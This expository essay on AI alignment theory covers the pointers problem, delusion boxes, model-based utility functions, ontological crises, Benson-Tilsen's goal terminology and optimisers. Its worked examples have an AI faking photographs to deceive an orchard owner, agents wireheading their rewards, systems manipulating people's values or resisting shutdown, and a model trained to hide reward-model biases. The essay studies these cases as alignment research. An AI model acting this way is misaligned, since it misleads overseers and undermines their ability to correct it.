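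People nevertheless care about the things themselves and not just their own estimates. Someone who wants a friend to be happy would not be satisfied if the friend were miserable but hid it well. People also care about strangers they will never meet, so they may never find out whether the world is as they want it to be. But latent variables are parts of a model and may correspond to nothing outside it. Wentworth asks what an AI system should do for a person who values the happiness of ghosts, if there are no ghosts.

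The *pointers problem* is to find which variables in the world, or in another system's model, correspond to the latent variables in a person's model. Solving it also requires defining "correspond".

Suppose an orchard owner asks an AI system for as many healthy trees as possible and checks on them through photographs. Under plan A, the system grows 60 healthy trees and the owner believes there are 60. Under plan B, it fakes the photographs, so the owner believes there are 95 healthy trees when there are none. Plan B wins by 95 to 60 if the system scores the plans by the owner's estimate, but plan A wins by 60 to 0 if it scores them by the actual number of healthy trees.

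The risk of discovery may not deter a system that scores plans by the owner's estimate. If the owner discovers the fraud with probability *p*, and would then believe there were no trees, the average estimate under plan B is 95 × (1 − *p*). This is higher than 60 whenever *p* is below 35/95, or about 37%, so the system would fake the photographs even with a one in three chance of getting caught.

One improvement is to describe each plan to the owner in advance and ask which is best. The owner would reject plan B, but Wentworth points out that this method relies on people being able to predict what a plan will do. Their world models may be inaccurate, or may be unable to represent the plan at all, just as genetic engineering might have made no sense to a premodern thinker. In a hypothetical plan C, the system treats the soil with a fungus that helps roots absorb water. The owner thinks all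 fungi harm trees and expects only 10 to survive, but 80 do.

| Plan | Trees the owner expects on hearing the plan | Trees the owner believes in afterwards | Healthy trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: plant and water | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| B: fake the photographs | 0 | 95 | 0 |
| C: treat the soil with a fungus | 10 | 80 | 80 |

Asking in advance selects plan A, asking afterwards selects plan B, and counting the trees selects plan C. The owner wants the result of the count, but the system can use that result only if it can identify what the owner would count. Its model might represent leaf area, sap flow and soil chemistry, with no variable for "healthy tree". A person or procedure then has to decide which combinations of those measurements qualify as one.

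Wentworth does not think this is hopeless. Trees form a pattern that recurs in many places, and examining one tree teaches us about others. An alien with a very different world model would have reason to notice the same pattern. Ghosts and perpetual motion machines probably don't correspond to any such pattern.

Watching what people do is not enough to solve the problem, because their choices depend on their estimates. Choices also don't show how much people value things they cannot affect. If the owner's total satisfaction is a sum over a hundred concerns, and a decision changes only the third, the owner can decide by comparing that term alone, and an observer would learn nothing about the other 99.

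### Tracking the truth

Abram Demski's *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021) treats the mismatch between two world models as one of five related problems. The second is that people lack the processing power to evaluate their options properly. The third is that nobody can write out human values in full, so a short specification has to refer to them. The fourth is that behaviour is consistent with many different values, and the fifth is that a system that serves people's values may gain by manipulating them.

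Demski illustrates the mismatch with depression. People talk about it as a single hidden condition that causes various symptoms, but many psychologists think it is a cluster of problems that reinforce one another. In the example, humans can understand only the single-condition account, while an AI system models the cluster in detail and has no single variable for depression. The system should not aim to convince people that they have cured depression. It also should not replace its better model with theirs, because it would then be less able to help.

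As Demski describes it, Wentworth suggests translating between the two models as faithfully as possible. Demski objects that there may be no good translation, in which case the system should fail gracefully instead of acting on the least bad one. He suggests judging the system from the point of view of the people it serves, who should have grounds to believe that its estimate of depression rises and falls with actual depression. It would not be enough for the system's estimate to agree with theirs, because the system could produce agreement by fooling them.

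This lets people trust a system's judgement over their own. Most people would accept that an outstanding psychiatrist could assess depression better than they could, even if they couldn't follow the psychiatrist's theory. The owner of the orchard might likewise trust an experienced forester's count of healthy trees. But people still have to judge what counts as better tracking, and Demski accepts that this judgement is subjective where the variable may not objectively exist.

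### The delusion box

Plan B deceives the owner, but an agent can also falsify its own observations. Ring and Orseau studied this in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) with an imaginary device, the *delusion box*, which lets an agent alter its observations before it receives them. At each step the agent chooses an ordinary action and a program for the box. If the surroundings produce an observation *o* and the program is *d*, the agent receives *d*(*o*). The box starts with a program that leaves observations unchanged.

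An agent that maximises reward has an obvious use for the box if the reward is part of what it observes. It can program the box to report the maximum reward, 1, at every step. Let *P* be the probability that the agent assigns to the box's existence, and let *r* be its average reward without using the box. The agent expects at least *P* per step if it uses the box. If it does not, it expects at most *Pr* + (1 − *P*), even on the generous assumption that it would get a perfect reward in a world without a box. Using the box is better once

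*P* > 1/(2 − *r*).

An agent that earns an average of 0.6 without the box will therefore switch to it by the time it is about 71% sure that the box exists, and one that earns 0.9 will switch by the time it is about 91% sure. Ring and Orseau assume that exploration can make the agent confident enough.

They argue that two other kinds of agent would use the box too. An agent whose goal is a certain pattern of observations can feed itself the shortest sequence that counts as success, and one that tries to predict its observations can feed itself a predictable sequence. Both have to block out the real world to do this, whereas the reward-maximising agent can change the reward and leave the rest of its observations alone. Only an agent that seeks knowledge avoids constant use of the box, because it learns most from the complicated world outside.

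As with the overheating thermostat, whether these agents have missed their target depends on what counts as the target. The designers wanted something to happen in the world, but the goal representation refers only to observations, and the box provides exactly the right ones. Ring and Orseau remark that the agent, from its own perspective, is "just doing its job".

### Scoring the model instead of the observations

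Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proposes a remedy that changes what the goal representation refers to. An agent should first infer a model of its environment from its actions and observations, then calculate utility from the state of that model. Hibbard gives the example of his dogs. He can't see them, but he is content because he believes they are resting in the kitchen. Covering his eyes would not make the dogs any happier, and would make it harder for him to look after them.

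One of his two worked examples has an on-off variable that takes a new random value every four steps and keeps it in between. The agent scores 1 at each step if the action it chose one step earlier matches the variable, and 0 otherwise. Once it has learned the pattern, it can predict the variable correctly on three steps out of four and has to guess on the other, so its average score is (3 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. If it turns on the delusion box, it can no longer see the variable and has to guess every time, so its average drops to 0.5.

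The result would be different if the same agent's score depended on whether its action matched its observation, because the agent could set every observation to match its action.

| What the agent's score depends on | Average score with the box off | Average score with the box on |
|---|---|---|
| The variable, as represented in the agent's model | 0.875 | 0.5 |
| The observation | 0.875 | 1 |

The two agents behave differently only when the box is on, so an observer would find no difference in their goals while it is off. Hibbard also proves that, under certain assumptions, an agent will not rewrite its own utility function to get round the problem. These include that the environment cannot read or alter the agent's program, and that the agent changes itself only when it expects a strict improvement. Rewriting the function would not count as one, because a future in which the agent pursues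 something else is no better by its present standards.

Hibbard demonstrates the remedy with examples but does not prove that it works for a broad class of agents. The agent in the example keeps its sensors clear because it needs new information. In a completely predictable environment, it would have no reason to value further observation once it had learned an accurate model. The remedy also requires an accurate model. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard notes that someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair.

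The designer also has to specify the goal before the agent has learned its model. Hibbard proposes writing a description, such as "John Smith" together with his health, which the agent later matches to something in the model. The description may match nothing, or several things. He thinks designers will know enough about the physical world to write good descriptions, which may be reasonable for John Smith but is harder to accept for something like human wellbeing. An agent with a model-based utility function has less reason to deceive itself, but its designer now faces Wentworth's problem.

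### When the world model is replaced

A description that matches the right thing may stop matching it when the agent learns more. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) imagines an agent that knows classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature. Its programmers have defined temperature by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not fundamental and may not appear in its model. It now has an *ontological crisis*, meaning that its goal refers to things that its new ontology, or inventory of what exists, does not contain.

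An agent whose goal refers only to its observations would avoid this crisis, since the set of possible observations stays the same whatever the agent believes about physics. But de Blanc, like Hibbard, finds such a goal unsatisfactory because it encourages the agent to manipulate its observations. He looks instead for a way to translate the old goal into the new model.

His method assigns to each state in the new model a set of probabilities over states in the old one. The utility of a new state is then the average utility of the old states it might correspond to. A program chooses the probabilities by searching for translations in both directions that let each model predict the other's behaviour and observations as accurately as possible. Only the structure of the models matters, so renaming the states makes no difference.

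De Blanc tested this on an agent in a corridor. The agent can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. Its goal is to stand in the rightmost cell. It believes the corridor has four cells, then discovers that there are five. After ten runs from random starting points, the best translation matched the ends in the new model to the ends in the old one and divided the new middle cell almost equally between the old second and third cells.

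The table shows this translation with rounded probabilities. De Blanc's agent had the old fourth cell as its goal, and the bottom row applies his translation to a different goal.

| New cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corresponding old cell | 1 | 2 | 2 or 3, about 50% each | 3 | 4 |
| Utility if the goal was old cell 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Utility if the goal was old cell 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

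For de Blanc's agent, the translation gives the intuitive answer, which is to stand at the right end. An agent whose goal is the old third cell is a harder case, because that cell was both two steps from the left end and next to the right end. In the longer corridor, these descriptions pick out different cells, and the translation ranks the one next to the right end higher. The original goal didn't determine which description mattered, because both always picked out the same cell in the old model.

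De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It works only for models that have a finite number of states and share the same sensors and actions, and it becomes impractical to calculate for large models. A review posted under Wentworth's essay proposes building the translation in from the start. The agent's goal would refer only to a permanent core model that left many details open, and every more detailed theory the agent considered would come with a mapping back to that core. The agent could then learn a lot without a crisis, as long as the core was loose enough to fit the world.

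People face such crises too, and Demski uses Wentworth's example of ghosts to show why a formal translation may not be enough. Someone whose whole morality centres on keeping ancestral ghosts happy learns that there are none. They might continue to value honesty and family without the ghosts, or they might abandon every value the ghosts had justified and keep only simple pleasures. They might also work out which values the belief in ghosts had distorted and discard only those. They might not trust their immediate reaction, and might want time and help to think.

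One commenter replied that most of a person's values do not depend on ghosts, so losing the belief would change them little. That is probably true of most people who give up the belief, but it is less reassuring for an artificial agent with a single explicit utility function, which might have no other values to guide it.

### Teaching a pointer by example

If nobody can write an adequate description of the target, perhaps a system could learn one from examples. In an earlier essay, *Stable Pointers to Value II* (2018), Demski considers a system that learns to build bridges from labelled examples of success and failure. If it learns to recognise success from camera images, it can register a success by playing a video of a bridge in front of the camera. The trainers can label such tricks as failures, but they cannot think of them all in advance.

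A better design separates the world model from the goal. The system learns a model of the physical world by predicting its observations, and then learns which states of that model count as a successful bridge. It should reject a new trick with a video, since its model would contain no bridge. The design also offers a way to handle an ontological crisis, because the system can relearn what counts as success from the original examples whenever its world model changes.

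However, the design has a serious flaw, because the system might learn that "a bridge" means "a situation that the people labelling the examples recorded as a bridge". Suppose the labellers made 10 mistakes in 1,000 examples. The intended meaning fits 990 of the labels, and the unintended one fits all 1,000. If the labellers made no mistakes, the two fit equally well. More examples of failure cannot help, because every label the trainers add is also a fact about what the labellers recorded.

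Demski suggests asking people about imaginary cases, such as a bridge in a world without labellers. Someone who understood the question would say it was still a bridge, which would count against the unintended meaning. The system would have to describe its hypotheses in terms people could understand, which is itself a difficult problem.

Manipulation can be a problem even for a system with the right pointer. *Wireheading* is the usual name for an agent seizing control of its own reward, after experiments in which rats neglected food to stimulate the pleasure centres of their brains. Demski calls this the easy problem of wireheading, because an agent can avoid it by judging plans with its present utility function instead of predicting its future reward. The hard problem arises when the goal is to give people what they want. A system with this goal might persuade the owner of the orchard to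 want a lawn, which is much easier to provide than healthy trees.

One solution is to have the system serve the owner's current values. It then gains nothing by changing them, but its goal shifts whenever they do, so it may later undo its own work. Another is to fix the goal to the values the owner has when the system starts. The goal is then stable, but if the owner later changes their mind, the system may resist the change and even try to prevent the owner from shutting it down.

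### A pointer or a list of habits

Language models make it possible to ask which kind of representation training has produced. In 2025 Marks and colleagues ran an auditing game in which researchers tried to discover a model's hidden objective. According to *Diff Mining* (2026), the model had learned 52 false beliefs about the preferences of reward models, the systems that developers use to score a model's answers during training. One was that reward models prefer recipes with chocolate, even where chocolate is inappropriate. Another was that they penalise a certain feature of code in the programming language Kotlin. The model was then trained further to hide these biases.

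A model that puts chocolate in a fish stew might have either kind of representation. It might have a list of separate habits, such as one for recipes and one for Kotlin. Or it might have a single objective, to get high scores from reward models, and 52 beliefs in its world model about how to do so. That objective would be a pointer, and the beliefs would specify what it pointed to.

*Diff Mining* presents a method that uses differences in logits, the scores a model assigns to possible next words, to detect what a model has learned in fine-tuning, the additional training that developers give to an existing model. For the model in the auditing game, the words that stood out included "Kotlin", "chocolate" and "AI", the last of which is the common theme of all 52 biases. The first two would probably appear under either explanation. "AI" is slightly better evidence for something beyond a list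 of habits, since a habit of adding chocolate to recipes doesn't require the concept of AI. But the word might appear because the model had learned facts about AI reward models, whether or not its objective referred to them.

A much better test uses reward-model biases that the model knows about but that training never rewarded it for exploiting. A model that had only learned a list of habits should not exploit these biases, while one that aimed to please reward models should do so as soon as it believed they existed. Even this test would not be conclusive, because a model might pick up a new habit directly from reading that AI systems behave in a certain way, without caring what reward models prefer.

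Researchers could help separate these explanations by convincing the model that reward models actually give lower scores to recipes with chocolate, without rewarding or penalising any of its own recipes. The model should then stop adding chocolate if it has a pointer, but would probably continue if it has a habit.

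## What makes a representation count as a goal

A heating controller might store the number 20 in two places, once as the temperature to maintain and once as yesterday's average. Only the first is a goal, because the controller uses it to decide when to run the heater. If an engineer rewired the controller to use the second entry that way instead, the second entry would become the goal, even though neither number had changed.

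Finding a representation is only part of finding a goal, because whether the representation counts as a goal also depends on how the system uses it. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's terms telopheme, telophore and telotect are an attempt to work out how much of the system is involved in that use.

### The question about a mind's effects

The terms developed from an earlier essay in which Benson-Tilsen (2023), who writes online as tsvibt, asked what determines a mind's effects. He wanted to know how people could create powerful minds and specify their effects. He reworded the question many times because the easy answers fit the wording but didn't help.

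Benson-Tilsen defined a mind's effects as all the ways in which the world differs from how it would have been without that mind. He was interested in the direction of these effects rather than their size, and only in the ultimate ones. For example, a family moving house packs its plates into boxes and later unpacks them, so you can't tell much about the family's goal from the full boxes. One commenter was suspicious of the distinction between ultimate and temporary effects, because no effect is reversible in a timeless picture of the universe. A powerful bomb also has large effects for its size, so Benson-Tilsen limited "mind" to things that have large effects in the same way that humanity reshaped the Earth.

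All of a mind's neurons or transistors, together with its surroundings, determine what it does, but knowing this doesn't tell anyone which change would produce which effect. Benson-Tilsen compares giving this answer to pointing at a whole computer when asked where it does addition. A useful answer might name the processor, the memory or the graphics chip, depending on what the computer is adding.

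Another answer is trial and error: people run the mind, see what it does, adjust it and repeat. Benson-Tilsen agrees that this would work for anyone who could check every case, but even a program that sorts lists has too many cases to check. A list of 20 different items can be ordered in about 2.4 billion billion ways, and a computer testing a billion per second would need about 77 years to test them all.

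Benson-Tilsen calls it a shell game to say that a mind's manufacturer determines the mind's effects. A mind that people designed and controlled in every detail would be nearly useless, because the reason to make one is to discover things they don't know. If it makes discoveries on its own, people still have to explain what determines its effects after that.

He ended up looking for an element that would change the mind's effects if it were different, and that someone outside the mind could use to choose them. This element could be a separate object, but it could also be a virtue the mind holds to, a tendency that reinforces itself, or a parliamentary way of making decisions. He accepted that some minds might contain no such element.

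Two months later, in *telopheme telophore and telotect*, he decided that he had been looking for a rudder, which can steer a boat only if the boat is already moving. Talk of putting a goal into an agent suggests that the agent has a slot for one, and talk of pointing an agent suggests that it can already go wherever somebody points it. He instead asked what a mind must be like for any element to determine its effects.

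### Three terms and an idealised agent

A *telopheme* is the element of a mind that specifies its ultimate effects. A *telophore* is a set of elements that makes this specification effective, where no smaller part of the set would do so. A *telotect* is everything that builds the telophore and writes the telopheme. The names combine the Greek *telos* (goal or end) with endings that mean roughly "sayer", "bearer" (as in *phosphorus*, light-bearer) and "builder" (as in *architect*).

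Benson-Tilsen's main example is the idealised agent of decision theory. For each plan *a*, the agent predicts the probability *P*(*w* | *a*) of every possible world *w*. It then carries out the plan with the highest average utility:

*a*\* = argmax over *a* of Σ *P*(*w* | *a*) × *U*(*w*)

The utility function *U* is the telopheme. The agent is omnipotent, meaning it can bring about any possible world, and *Cartesian*, meaning it stands outside the world it acts on. Real agents are part of the world they act on. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the obstacles to a theory of such agents, points out that they must reason about themselves as physical systems whose parts can change and work against each other. The idealised agent has none of these problems, so it is the easiest case for applying the three terms.

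Suppose plan A would produce an orchard, plan B a lawn and plan C a pond, and the utility function gives these worlds scores of 10, 3 and 1. The table shows what happens when four different agents contain this function.

| The rest of the agent | Plan it carries out | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts correctly and picks the highest score | A | Orchard |
| Predicts correctly and picks the lowest score | C | Pond |
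| Confuses the results of A and C, and picks the highest score | C | Pond |
| Chooses plans without using the scores | Any | Unrelated to the scores |

The scores are the same in every row, so something else must also help make the orchard the first agent's goal. In the last row, the scores don't influence anything. Benson-Tilsen writes that a telopheme without a telophore is "just an inscription on a box", and labelling the box "utility function" doesn't change that.

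He suggests that the idealised agent's utility function determines the world *densely*, *knowably* and *wieldily*. A dense telopheme is small compared with the behaviour it determines. Suppose an agent makes ten yes-or-no decisions and receives a yes-or-no signal before each one. A full table of its behaviour needs an entry for every possible sequence of signals, or 2 + 4 + … + 1,024 = 2,046 entries. If there are 16 possible final worlds, 4 bits are enough to name the best one, and the agent can work out the whole table from those bits and its world model.

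The function determines the world knowably because anyone who understands the agent's structure can see that the agent will bring about whichever world scores highest, even without knowing what steps it will take. The function does so wieldily if people can specify what they care about by writing a new function that gives some other world the highest score. Benson-Tilsen argued earlier that neurons and transistors probably fail this test, because they are not the sort of thing people's concerns are about. Even a utility function passes only if people's descriptions of possible worlds translate faithfully into the agent's. He calls this a "big if", and it is essentially the pointers problem.

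An element can meet one condition for counting as a goal and fail another. For example, a single transistor whose failure would wreck a mind has a large influence for its size, but nobody could use it to choose the mind's direction.

Telopheme, telophore and telotect do not correspond exactly to goal representation, optimiser and goal-making process. A thermostat's dial is a goal representation, but a telopheme specifies the ultimate effects of a whole mind, so neither the dial nor a subgoal in a larger plan would qualify as one. The telophore includes the optimiser's search, the accuracy of the world model and sometimes a person outside the machine. The telotect includes training, evolution and any decision by which a mind changes itself. Benson-Tilsen also counts logical facts as part of the telotect, such as the tendency of a certain kind of search to favour strategic agents. He has no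 separate term for the target.

### How much belongs to the telophore

Benson-Tilsen requires the telophore to be minimal so that it doesn't include everything in the idealised agent except the utility function. He thinks that would be too much, because nobody could then know that the function was the agent's goal without knowing everything else about the agent.

Even if the world model contains millions of facts, we need to know only that it correctly predicts the results of the plans the agent could follow. Knowing how the agent learns may be enough to establish this. Suppose an agent is 99% sure of a wrong theory about its heater and gives the right theory a probability of 1%. Each observation is four times as probable under the right theory as under the wrong one. After ten observations, the odds are 4¹⁰ to 99, or more than 10,000 to 1, in favour of the right theory. If we know that the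 agent updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and considers the right theory, we can predict this outcome without seeing the observations. Similarly, we can know that a theorem prover will reach only valid conclusions without knowing what those conclusions are.

This works only for matters the agent gets evidence about. Benson-Tilsen also makes an exception for "hypothetical demons", by which he seems to mean hypotheses that take control of the agent considering them.

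He sometimes argues about what the agent must contain and sometimes about what an observer must know about it. If somebody deleted all the facts from the world model, the agent would perform badly until it relearned them. The learning procedure is therefore enough for an agent that has time to learn, but an agent with only one chance to act also needs the facts. A minimal telophore also need not be unique. An agent with two complete planners, each able to take over if the other fails, has two minimal sets, one for each planner.

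The telophore must also be sufficient. The agent's decision theory, its rule for choosing among options, is not sufficient by itself to turn a goal into action. Without a world model, it has no predictions to work with, so it can't choose a plan that leads to the orchard.

If a human can modify a mind in any way and that mind has a telopheme, nothing inside the mind fully explains why the telopheme survives. It survives because the human examined it and left it alone. Benson-Tilsen concludes that the telophore extends across both the mind and the human. Similarly, an engineer who predicted a home's temperatures for the next ten years from the thermostat setting alone would be wrong as soon as the household changed the setting. The same reasoning implies that tests of a correctable machine in isolation can't establish its ultimate effects, because those also depend on what its overseers will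 want and whether the machine will influence them.

### The encrypted goal and the agent that rewrites itself

Suppose somebody encrypts an agent's utility function, and the agent decrypts it whenever it makes a decision. The function still determines what happens, but outsiders can't predict or choose the outcome unless they learn how the agent decrypts the function. Benson-Tilsen asks whether the encrypted function is still a telopheme and leaves the question open.

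Whether a representation is knowable and wieldy depends partly on the observer. Someone with the key can read the encrypted function and rewrite it, so it meets both conditions for that person. With public-key encryption, where anyone can encrypt a message but only the holder of a private key can decrypt it, outsiders could even give the agent a new goal without being able to read the present one. It seems best to say that the encrypted function is the agent's goal representation for any observer, and that calling it a "telopheme" adds a claim about what particular people can do with it.

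Another hard case is an agent that replaces its own decision theory. *Causal decision theory* (CDT) recommends the action whose consequences would be best. Suppose that a reliable predictor will examine the agent's program tomorrow. The predictor will put $1 million in a closed box if the program would take only that box, and will leave it empty if the program would also take a visible $1,000. When an agent that follows CDT later chooses, it takes the $1,000 as well, because the box's contents are already fixed, and gets only $1,000. But if it considers the problem today, it can see that changing its program would cause the predictor to fill the box. CDT therefore recommends that the agent stop following CDT. The replacement, sometimes called Son-of-CDT, takes only the closed box and gets $1 million.

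The utility function, which assigns value to money, is the same before and after the change. Benson-Tilsen infers that CDT was not part of the telophore, because the agent chose to remove it. CDT belonged to the telotect, since it helped create the decision theory that replaced it. To find a telophore, he advises looking for what the telotect leaves unchanged.

This advice is hard to apply to a mind that is still changing. Before the rewrite, CDT determined the agent's actions, and an observer could have mistaken it for a permanent part of the agent. In *An important thing that the AGI alignment field never understood*, Benson-Tilsen describes an agent that updates by Bayes' rule. The agent gains and drops hypotheses, but its rules for updating them seem to stay the same. He does not think this solves the problem of stability, and he expects the same difficulty in an agent with a utility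 function.

Once a telophore exists, the mind should want the same things and have the same ultimate effects however it came about. Biological evolution is therefore part of humanity's telotect but mostly not part of its telophore. History can still enter into someone's reasons, though, as when they want children partly because they know that evolution produced them and would like to see more of themselves in humanity. Benson-Tilsen also can't say whether the telophore of a democratic society begins when people invent democracy or when they put it into practice, and he admits that we lack the concepts to draw tight boundaries here.

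### A drive with no object

Benson-Tilsen thinks that humans have no telopheme, "at least not yet", but suspects that nearly all minds have a telophore. His original example of a telophore without a telopheme was a childless person who has a drive to protect their children. The drive exists in some sense, but there is nobody for the person to protect. When a child is born, the drive attaches to that child and becomes the pursuit of a goal. He borrows the psychoanalytic term *cathexis* for this attachment and compares it to filling in a blank in the telopheme.

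Benson-Tilsen later added a note calling this a strange way to describe the case. The drive could also be described as a standing preference to protect whichever child turns out to be one's own. The person then already has a goal before the birth, and the birth only determines which child it concerns. This makes it easier to understand why someone would buy a cot and move to a safer street before having children. Benson-Tilsen now prefers to say that the telophore is a kind of *meta-preference*, a preference about what preferences to have or how to form them. The telopheme and the telophore are then no longer well separated.

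### Where a liking for blueberries is

When a person picks up some blueberries, the act expresses something the person values, and Benson-Tilsen asks where in the person that value is. The circuits that control the hands would be different if the hands were very small or had extra fingers. The person's visual system has learned to notice blueberries more readily than other people's does, and spatial memory keeps track of where the nearest ones are. All of these help to produce the behaviour, and all have been shaped by doing so before.

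Benson-Tilsen disputes the natural objection that these circuits merely serve a value stored deeper in the brain, arguing that liking blueberries requires knowing what they are, which in turn requires some way of interacting with them. The hands could be different, as long as something does their job.

People who lose the use of their hands go on liking blueberries. This suggests that hands belong to the telotect, because they helped to form the value, and that the value no longer needs them. *Ah Motiva 2* (2025), where Benson-Tilsen reworks the example, offers a better reason to include hands in the telophore. Referring to something means being able to get to the thing as it really is, including any features the person hasn't discovered yet. If a shop sells similar-looking bilberries as blueberries, somebody who wants real blueberries needs a way to detect the difference, such as tasting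 the fruit, cutting it open or asking a botanist. The value therefore depends on some means of investigation, but not on every circuit involved today, and a minimal telophore could leave most of them out.

Benson-Tilsen argues in the same essay that a friendship is spread more widely through the mind. People notice a friend across the street sooner than a slight acquaintance, and noticing a friend they have drifted away from may renew the friendship. An activity they used to share with the friend can do the same by making them miss the friend. If somebody deleted all these memories and habits and left only a warm feeling, the feeling might soon fade. Yet he concedes that a trusted note saying someone is a good friend might be enough to express the value. Human values may therefore be spread out because of how human minds happen to work, and a mind with a tidier design might keep its values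 separate from its other parts.

The philosopher Sara Aronowitz, in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, also doubts that explicit representations contain everything a person values. Researchers have taken two kinds of representation from reinforcement learning, one of the expected value of actions and the other of the reward that outcomes bring. Aronowitz argues that neither fully accounts for human and animal values.

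A commenter on *telopheme telophore and telotect* suggested that a telophore does something like *symbol grounding*, the connection of symbols to the things they mean. A dictionary explains "blueberry" with other words, but eventually something other than a word has to connect the entry to the fruit. The commenter proposed that a telophore similarly connects a description of a goal to effects in the world. Benson-Tilsen thought this was "definitely like symbol grounding", but noted that the usual term emphasises knowledge and meaning. The commenter then suggested "value grounding", and Benson-Tilsen agreed that values have an important connection with knowledge.

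The analogy is helpful as long as it doesn't obscure the difference between understanding a goal and pursuing it. A botanist who dislikes blueberries can still identify them, so the word "blueberry" is grounded in the botanist's mind, but the botanist has no goal of getting any. Grounding explains why a goal is about blueberries rather than bilberries, but not why someone reaches for them.

### When the goal is a way of deciding

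Another commenter noticed that some telophemes, such as democracy, freedom, justice and corrigibility, seem to constrain their own telophores. For example, a mind whose goal is democratic decision-making can't pursue it by just any method. Benson-Tilsen replied that this showed that "the concepts as I've laid them out don't really work". He now thinks that liking a certain process, or a certain property of minds, is as much a value as liking a certain outcome, and he accepts that this blurs the distinction between telopheme and telophore.

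His later example of a parliament makes the problem clearer. People who value parliamentary government want a parliament to settle questions, including ones nobody has thought of yet. This value isn't itself a ranking of possible worlds. An observer could work out a ranking afterwards from the parliament's decisions, but working it out in advance might require simulating the debates in full.

For an agent with an ordinary utility function, an engineer can replace the planner with a faster one that reaches the same conclusions, and the agent's goal stays the same. But replacing a parliament with a computer that instantly produced the same laws would not satisfy people who value debate and persuasion, because the debates are part of their goal as well as helping to decide what happens.

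In *Ah Motiva 2*, Benson-Tilsen also concludes that a *process value* of this kind can last only if it can extend to new ways of thinking as well as new objects. He imagines a parliament that fails to understand a new technology powerful enough to shift control away from it. The parliament's procedures might still seem able to handle anything its members brought to it, but whoever understood the technology would have no reason to obey the parliament.

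Corrigibility raises a similar problem. When a corrigible agent finds a plan that looks good by its present standards, it doesn't simply carry the plan out, but considers that the plan may look good because its designers made a mistake. It treats its goals as a provisional and possibly mistaken expression of what its designers intended. Because this is a way of handling goals, it looks like part of the telophore, but it also affects which outcomes the agent will finally bring about, which is the telopheme's role.

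Benson-Tilsen made a related correction to his account of ontological crises. An agent whose old concepts have failed might reinterpret its past behaviour using its new concepts and adopt whatever goals would explain it. He first counted this procedure as part of the telotect, because it writes a new goal. In a later note he counted it as part of the telopheme, "in a form not yet understood by us". Two agents with the same original goal but different rules for reinterpreting it could end up pursuing different things, so the rules help specify the ultimate effects. He added that if such rules draw on the whole mind, the idea of a telopheme is "just confused".

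These retractions seriously weaken the hope that every mind contains a small, separate element that people could read and rewrite. The terms still work for the idealised agent and for a heating controller, where the goal and the machinery can vary independently, but they work badly for people, parliaments and corrigible agents, the cases Benson-Tilsen most wanted to understand. The argument about the inscription on the box still holds for these cases, because it requires only that a representation can't produce effects by itself, which is true wherever one draws the boundary. It is also worth asking what a mind changes about itself and what it keeps, even without a sharp line between telotect and telophore.

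Benson-Tilsen has kept the practical aim but loosened the definitions. *Ah Motiva 2* starts from the requirement that a mind's values must let people specify the direction of its ultimate effects. It treats present concepts of value as provisional and argues that defining them precisely too soon would stop better ones from developing.

### Scaffolded agents

Some goals, unlike an inscription on a box, come with just enough machinery to use another system's. Mateusz Bagiński (2026), in *Scaffolded Reproducers, Scaffolded Agents*, calls these *scaffolded agents*. Such an agent can achieve its goals only by relying on "agentic machinery" that is not its own. Bagiński adapts the term from the philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith, who distinguishes organisms that reproduce by themselves, such as bacteria, from things that need another's reproductive machinery, such as viruses, which must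 enter a cell to reproduce.

A person using a hammer also relies on something outside their body, and Bagiński is unsure whether this makes them a scaffolded agent. He thinks the virus is different because it depends on its surroundings to carry it to a suitable cell, while the person has versatile hands and a brain that can think of ways to get a hammer or a substitute. A self-sufficient agent has such flexible equipment within its natural boundary and can complete itself for many different goals, whereas a scaffolded agent has to wait for the particular kind of thing that fits it.

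He describes a scaffolded agent as the dual, or mirror image, of an agent with a "goal-shaped hole", which has the machinery to pursue goals and lacks only a specification of what to do. A scaffolded agent has a goal but lacks the machinery to pursue it. It differs from the inscription on the box because it has hooks that attach it to machinery. A recipe in a closed book has no hooks, but a chain letter that promises good luck to anyone who copies it does, since the promise gets people to make copies.

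Bagiński gives the goals in a human mind as one example. If people mostly pursue one goal at a time, the same planning capacity may serve each goal in turn. Someone might plan a meal, then a journey, and then the meal again, using the same memory and foresight. Each goal would be a scaffolded agent that becomes active when it gets access to the planning capacity. He compares such goals to retroviruses that have become part of the human genome. This account would fit less well if many goals guided behaviour at once.

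Language models offer a more literal case. Developers often build an AI agent by connecting a language model to a program that gives the model a task and tools. The program may contain a detailed goal, but it can't work out how to achieve that goal without the model. One commenter wondered what kinds of virus could exist in such systems.

Bagiński is unsure whether a scaffolded agent should be called an agent, and offers "scaffolded optimizer" as a name that commits to less. By an optimiser he means anything that achieves a goal despite some range of obstacles, which is closer to Flint's optimising systems than to a mechanism that selects plans. The definition also depends on which machinery counts as a system's own. The planner in a person's brain belongs to that person, but not to any single goal it is used to achieve.

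## The optimiser: search, control and learned planning

A planner that can pursue one goal after another is an optimiser under almost any definition. The status of a thermostat's switch or a growing plant is less clear, although both reliably bring about particular outcomes. Hubinger and colleagues count a system as an optimiser only if it internally searches a space of options for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented within the system.

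Their definition concerns what happens inside a system, so two systems can behave identically even if only one is an optimiser. Suppose a room is at 17 degrees, and a heating controller has to bring it to 20 in three hours. Each hour with the heater on adds 2 degrees, and each hour with it off loses 1. One controller searches by using its world model to predict the result of all eight possible schedules, and picks on, on, off, one of those that end at 20. Another finds the same schedule without searching, by looking up 17 degrees in a table of starting temperatures and schedules.

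A planner and a table can give different actions when conditions change. If a weaker heater adds only 1 degree an hour, a planner with an updated world model will find that the heater must stay on for all three hours. The table still gives on, on, off, which leaves the room at 18 degrees.

Most networks that classify images are like the bottle cap. Training optimised them, but the finished network turns each image into a label without searching for anything.

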